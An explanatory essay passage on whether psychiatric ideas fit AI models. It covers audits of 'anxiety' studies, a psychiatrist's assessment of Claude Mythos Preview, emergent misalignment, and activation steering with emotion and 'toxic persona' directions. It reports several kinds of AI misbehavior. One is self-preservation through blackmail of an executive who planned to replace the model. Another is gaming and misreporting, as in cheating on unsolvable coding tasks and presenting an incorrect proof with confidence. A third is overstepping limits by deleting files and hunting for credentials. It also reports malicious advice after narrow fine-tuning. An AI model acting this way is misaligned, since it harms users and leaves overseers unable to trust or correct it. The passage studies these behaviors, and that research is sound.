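Other studies share the anxiety study's problem. Of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited, 31 applied a psychiatric term to a machine, and no study of a machine trained on text ran a test that could exclude extrapolation. A forecast is one such test, but researchers cannot use it when training has put the state into the weights. For those cases, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", a copy of the model from before the training that reads the training material in its context. If reading alone produces the same change, the training may have done no more than a description would. In 13 of the 43 studies, the data already favored an alternative explanation, usually because a description or an instruction alone reproduced at least part of the change.

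None of the studies met all three of the audit's criteria. A study must show that the AI system differs from an identical copy that did not go through the same history, rule out every explanation other than a process shared with people, and show that this process fits one psychiatric theory and not its rivals. Two language models coded the studies and classified 41 of them the same way, but no human coder has checked their work.

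Schulz and Scheuber set such a strict standard because they want to know when a machine can serve as a model of a human disorder. A weaker standard is enough for a safety engineer. If a chatbot gives worse advice after a user describes a car crash, the engineer has a problem whether the model is anxious or imitating anxious people.

An engineer needs evidence that the score goes with a change in behavior. Ben-Zion and colleagues cite earlier research in which emotional prompts changed models' behavior and amplified their biases, so a link is plausible. But when the University of Zurich announced the anxiety study, it listed the effect on performance in different applications as an open question. The slot-machine experiments come closer to providing this evidence because they recorded the models' bets.

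### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

For its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had an outside psychiatrist assess an early version of the model. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts behind behavior. They spent about 20 hours with the model in blocks of four to six hours. Each block was a single conversation, and the model had no memory of earlier blocks.

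The psychiatrist described the model as having a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with excellent reality testing, good impulse control and no psychosis. The psychiatrist listed its core concerns as aloneness and discontinuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth.

At least one of these concerns has a likely source in the training text. Anthropic trains its models partly on a document called Claude's constitution, which describes the model's moral status as uncertain. When Anthropic's researchers traced the model's statements of uncertainty about its own experience back to the training data, they often found text on the same subject, though they thought the statements were too varied to be memorized. Eleos AI Research, which conducted 259 interviews of its own, found that the model's account of itself closely matched the constitution's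 section on Claude's nature. The model's answers in an interview may therefore reflect what its developer wrote.

The psychiatrist also found the model "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word". In a patient this might be a symptom, but here it also casts doubt on the other findings. In the 1960s the psychologist Martin Orne described how people in experiments can pick up on what the experimenter expects and then produce it. A model this attentive could do the same for a therapist.

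Two of Anthropic's predictions from the assessment were that the model would probably judge its own reasoning accurately, and that it would function well while hiding distress rooted in fear of failure and a compulsive need to be useful. In one transcript elsewhere in the report, a tool returned no output and the model made 847 attempts to get around the fault, which fits a compulsion to be useful. In another, the model faced an inequality that cannot be proved and eventually presented an incorrect proof with confidence, which doesn't fit accurate self-assessment. Neither case was a planned test, and training that rewards finished tasks could explain both.

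Eleos compared the model's words with its choices more systematically. The model's stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks, which suggests that an interview is a poor way to predict behavior. The model tended to say that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

The psychiatrist also devised a test of 475 prompts to compare Claude models. Of these, 400 were meant to provoke one of eight psychological defenses, such as denial or projection, and the other 75 were controls. Mythos Preview's responses showed a defense 2% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, 11% for Opus 4.1 and 15% for Opus 4.

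Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, scored the responses. It might favor the style of closely related models, in which case part of the improvement would show only that newer models write more like Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't mention having a clinician score a sample to check. The interviews also identified intellectualization, or thinking excessively to avoid uncomfortable feelings, as one of the model's two main defenses. Yet all eight defenses together appeared in only 2% of responses, so the two methods may not be measuring the same thing.

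Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory and says their implications for real-world behavior are hard to predict. It used psychodynamic concepts to interpret the conversations, not as evidence that the model works as a person does.

### The assistant as a character

Psychological description might still work even if models do not resemble brains. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to imitate many characters, real and fictional, from its training text. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. To portray the Assistant, the model must represent its traits, beliefs and goals. Saying that the Assistant fears failure could then help predict its behavior, as it would for a character in a novel.

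Their best evidence is the surprising finding that models trained to insert security flaws into code go on to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the Assistant toward that kind of character. If so, training on the same code should do less damage when the user in the examples asks for flawed code, since complying with a request isn't a sign of malice. In experiments, models trained this way did not become broadly harmful.

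Schulz and Scheuber treat a learned character as one more alternative explanation to rule out, because a character who acts anxious need not reveal how anxiety works in people. An engineer can still find the character useful if its traits are stable across situations. This is the best case for the middle claim about the analogy, that psychological knowledge can predict behavior without a shared mechanism. But the predictions would reflect how people write about anxiety, which may differ from how anxious people behave.

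The theory also suggests how an interview could mislead. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a common goal of rogue AIs in fiction. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged this goal. The model seems to have made up a secret that suited the character, and a therapist who probes for a buried conflict might lead a model to make one up in the same way.

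Some behavior fits the theory badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to the model's limited skill in portraying the Assistant. They may be right, but the theory becomes harder to refute if we count humanlike behavior as evidence for it and never count strange behavior against it.

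They are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. If a company trained a model to keep users engaged, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user lost interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted to, and interviewing the characters would not reveal this drive. Engineers would have to compare behavior across many conversations, which is closer to the anomaly detection that Behzadan and colleagues proposed than to what a psychiatrist does.

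## Treating a machine: retraining, steering and therapy by text

Behzadan and colleagues argued that engineers cannot always shut down or reset a faulty agent, and often would not want to, because a reset also erases the useful things it has learned. They also warned that a small change in one part of a complex system can have unwanted effects elsewhere. Deleting a series of harmful experiences from an agent's memory, for example, might lead to behavior worse than the original fault. They concluded that treatment should correct the misbehavior while disturbing the rest of the agent as little as possible.

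They proposed two treatments. Correctional training gives the agent new experiences in a controlled setting to remedy the effects of the harmful ones, which they compared to behavioral therapy. The alternative is to manipulate the agent's reward signal from outside, which they compared to giving a patient antidepressants or antipsychotics.

### Copies and backups

The worry about side effects is reasonable, but engineers can copy the faulty system and test repairs on the copies, which doctors cannot do with a patient. They can try a drastic repair on one copy and a mild one on another, compare both with an untreated copy, and discard the failures. If a repair turns out to be harmful, they can restore a saved version. Doctors often cannot undo a treatment, so caution matters much more in medicine.

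Restoring a saved version of a system erases whatever it has learned since the save, which matters most for an agent that keeps learning on the job. It also does not recover files the agent deleted. The saved version may already have the fault. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, many of the model's overly aggressive behaviors were present before the company trained it to be an assistant. Testing a treatment on copies of the system reveals only the side effects that somebody thinks to test for.

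### Is reward a drug?

A sedative changes a patient's behavior within hours and then wears off, whereas a new reward changes the behavior of an agent that chooses by stored values only through further learning. If engineers have switched learning off, the new reward has no effect. If the agent has already learned from the new reward, it keeps its new habits after engineers restore the old one, until further learning changes them.

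For such an agent, the proposed medication is another form of retraining, but an agent that plans ahead may respond at once. Language models usually receive rewards only during training, so an ordinary conversation contains no reward signal to manipulate.

The comparison captures part of what some drugs do. If dopamine carries the prediction error, as Redish's model assumes, then a drug that blocks dopamine should also interfere with learning. But the comparison leaves out the drug's immediate effect, which is often why a doctor prescribes it.

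### Retraining

The clearest demonstration of retraining as a repair involves *emergent misalignment*, the spread of bad behavior from one narrow task to many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in models trained to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

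Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect in a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which gave malicious or unethical answers more than 10% of the time on their test questions. They trained it further on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, the rate had fallen to 0.1%, or one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

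In broader tests, all the kinds of misbehavior became rarer, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice lost most of its general malice but remained more likely to write insecure code, the original fault, than the one retrained on secure code. An engineer who tested only for malice would have missed this. More generally, training against the visible signs of a fault may teach a model to hide them without removing the fault.

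Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse. They had caused this one themselves with a short period of training, and they already had a test for it. The experiment also doesn't test the 2018 reason for preferring treatment to a reset, because the faulty model had learned nothing worth keeping and they could simply have gone back to the original GPT-4o.

The procedure closely resembles the correctional training that Behzadan and colleagues proposed, but it is also an obvious first thing for an engineer to try.

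### Steering

Steering is a closer counterpart to medication. A language model's internal activity as it processes text is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. They look for a direction in this space that is associated with a trait or state, then shift the activity in that direction while the model runs.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic for 171 emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, with a character who felt it, and then recorded the model's activity as it read the stories back. The direction for an emotion *e* is, in essence:

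*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m̄*

Here *m*ₑ is the average activity over the stories about that emotion, and *m̄* is the average across all the emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. To steer the model, researchers replace its activity *h* with:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*ₑ

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α subtracts the emotion. Steering works at once, like a fast-acting drug, and leaves the weights unchanged. But anything the model wrote while steered stays in its context after the steering stops.

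Wang and colleagues instead found their directions by training a second network to break GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They then looked for features that became more active after the training that caused misalignment, steered with the 1,000 most promising, and kept the ten that had the most control over misalignment. The strongest responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehavior in the misaligned models.

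In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report similar results in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and brought it close to normal in misaligned ones. They searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits Marks and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment, in which the training draws the model toward a malicious character.

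### The wrong sedative

Emotion directions also affect serious misbehavior. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model plays an email assistant that learns that a company executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. The two directions had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly. With "desperate" added, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained composed, so a therapist who relied on its words would have missed the problem.

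The results so far are what a clinician might expect, but a test on an early version of Mythos Preview contradicted that expectation. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before that point and had the model continue. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Adding frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "analytical" had the opposite effects.

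Anthropic did not expect the emotions to have this effect. The company suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think, much as people in a bad mood ruminate and feel less able to act. This may be right, but Anthropic proposed it after seeing the result. If relaxation had reduced the damage, psychologists would have had an explanation for that too. An engineer who prescribed relaxation on clinical grounds would have made this model more dangerous.

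The effect of steering also depends on its strength, sometimes in unexpected ways. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its own leverage. In another session, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it had not been given. Strongly adding a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped the search because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Subtracting the feature also stopped the search, but the model went about the task by ordinary means instead. The name of a direction does not reliably predict what it will do, so engineers have to measure its effect at each strength.

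### What the 847 attempts show

Anthropic tracked the emotion directions during the session in which Mythos Preview made 847 attempts to get around a broken tool. "Frustrated" peaked early, as the first commands failed. "Desperate" built up gradually and then fluctuated, and "sorry" rose near the end as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

This correlation does not show that desperation kept the model going. The model had also written comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate", and the signal may partly reflect those words. The evidence that the "desperate" signal can cause misbehavior comes from the blackmail and cheating experiments, which used a different model. To test whether it caused the 847 attempts, researchers would have to subtract it during such a session and see whether the model gave up sooner.

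Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity, so a rising signal also does not mean that the model was in a lasting mood. The directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, but the model can draw on earlier text, so a growing record of failures could keep producing a signal of desperation. In that case, the simplest treatment would be to remove the record.

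### Therapy by text

Wekenborg and colleagues tried a gentler method, mindfulness instructions, in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They first used standard texts to induce seven states, including anxiety, sadness and stress, in six language models, according to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026). They then gave the models instructions such as a breathing exercise, and the models' ratings of these states fell.

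The ratings fell unevenly. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels. He also notes that a neutral condition reduced the ratings far less, so time alone does not explain the drop.

But Schulz and Scheuber found a more serious problem in the study's own data. The mindfulness text also lowered ratings by more than half in models where nobody had induced any state. A lower rating is therefore poor evidence that the exercise relieved an induced state, and extrapolation could also explain the result here. This does not prove that the ratings are meaningless, since a breathing exercise can calm a healthy person too.

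Wekenborg and colleagues' sentence-completion task provides somewhat better evidence because it doesn't ask the model how it feels. After they induced sadness, the model completed sentences more negatively, as sad people do. Wekenborg said in Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026) that this bias disappeared after the mindfulness exercise, but conceded that a model might recognize the study's design and give the expected answers. According to Aceituno Cea, the researchers measured the bias in only one model.

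Even if the exercise works, starting a new conversation is usually a simpler cure. Wekenborg and colleagues changed only the context, not the weights, so the state they induced, like GPT-4's anxiety scores, ends with the conversation. Psychiatrists similarly distinguish a drug-induced disorder from an independent one partly by whether it persists after the drug wears off. The context that induced the state can return if the system saves notes for itself and reads them at the start of each conversation, but an engineer can delete the notes.

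Therapy by text could still be useful in a long session where starting again would lose valuable work. This is the 2018 argument for treatment, applied to a single session. Even then, the calming text would have to be a better option than copying the useful results into a new conversation.

### Repair without a diagnosis

Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* proposes the most ambitious plan for machine psychotherapy, which it calls "therapeutic alignment". The plan would borrow from human therapies to give an AI system coherent thinking, stable values and a willingness to accept correction. Its methods include rewarding the system for accepting correction and inspecting its internal activity. These are ordinary safety techniques described in clinical terms, and Watson and Hessami leave it to future research to test whether they work for particular dysfunctions.

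Some of the best results have come without psychiatry. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment without assigning it to any psychiatric category, and they used the psychological word "persona" only to label features that a statistical comparison had already picked out. Those features also gave earlier warning than the model's behavior did. The "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

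Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. The company had trouble tracing changes in the model's misbehavior during training to general internal mechanisms. In some cases, it found the source by searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the misbehavior, and found examples that had directly rewarded very similar behavior. Engineers can remove such examples without diagnosing a disorder in the model.

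The emotion directions better support psychological ideas. Anthropic suggests monitoring them as a warning sign, because desperation can arise in many situations that a list of specific bad behaviors would not cover. The company has already used signs of negative emotion during training to find badly framed tasks, which it then fixed.
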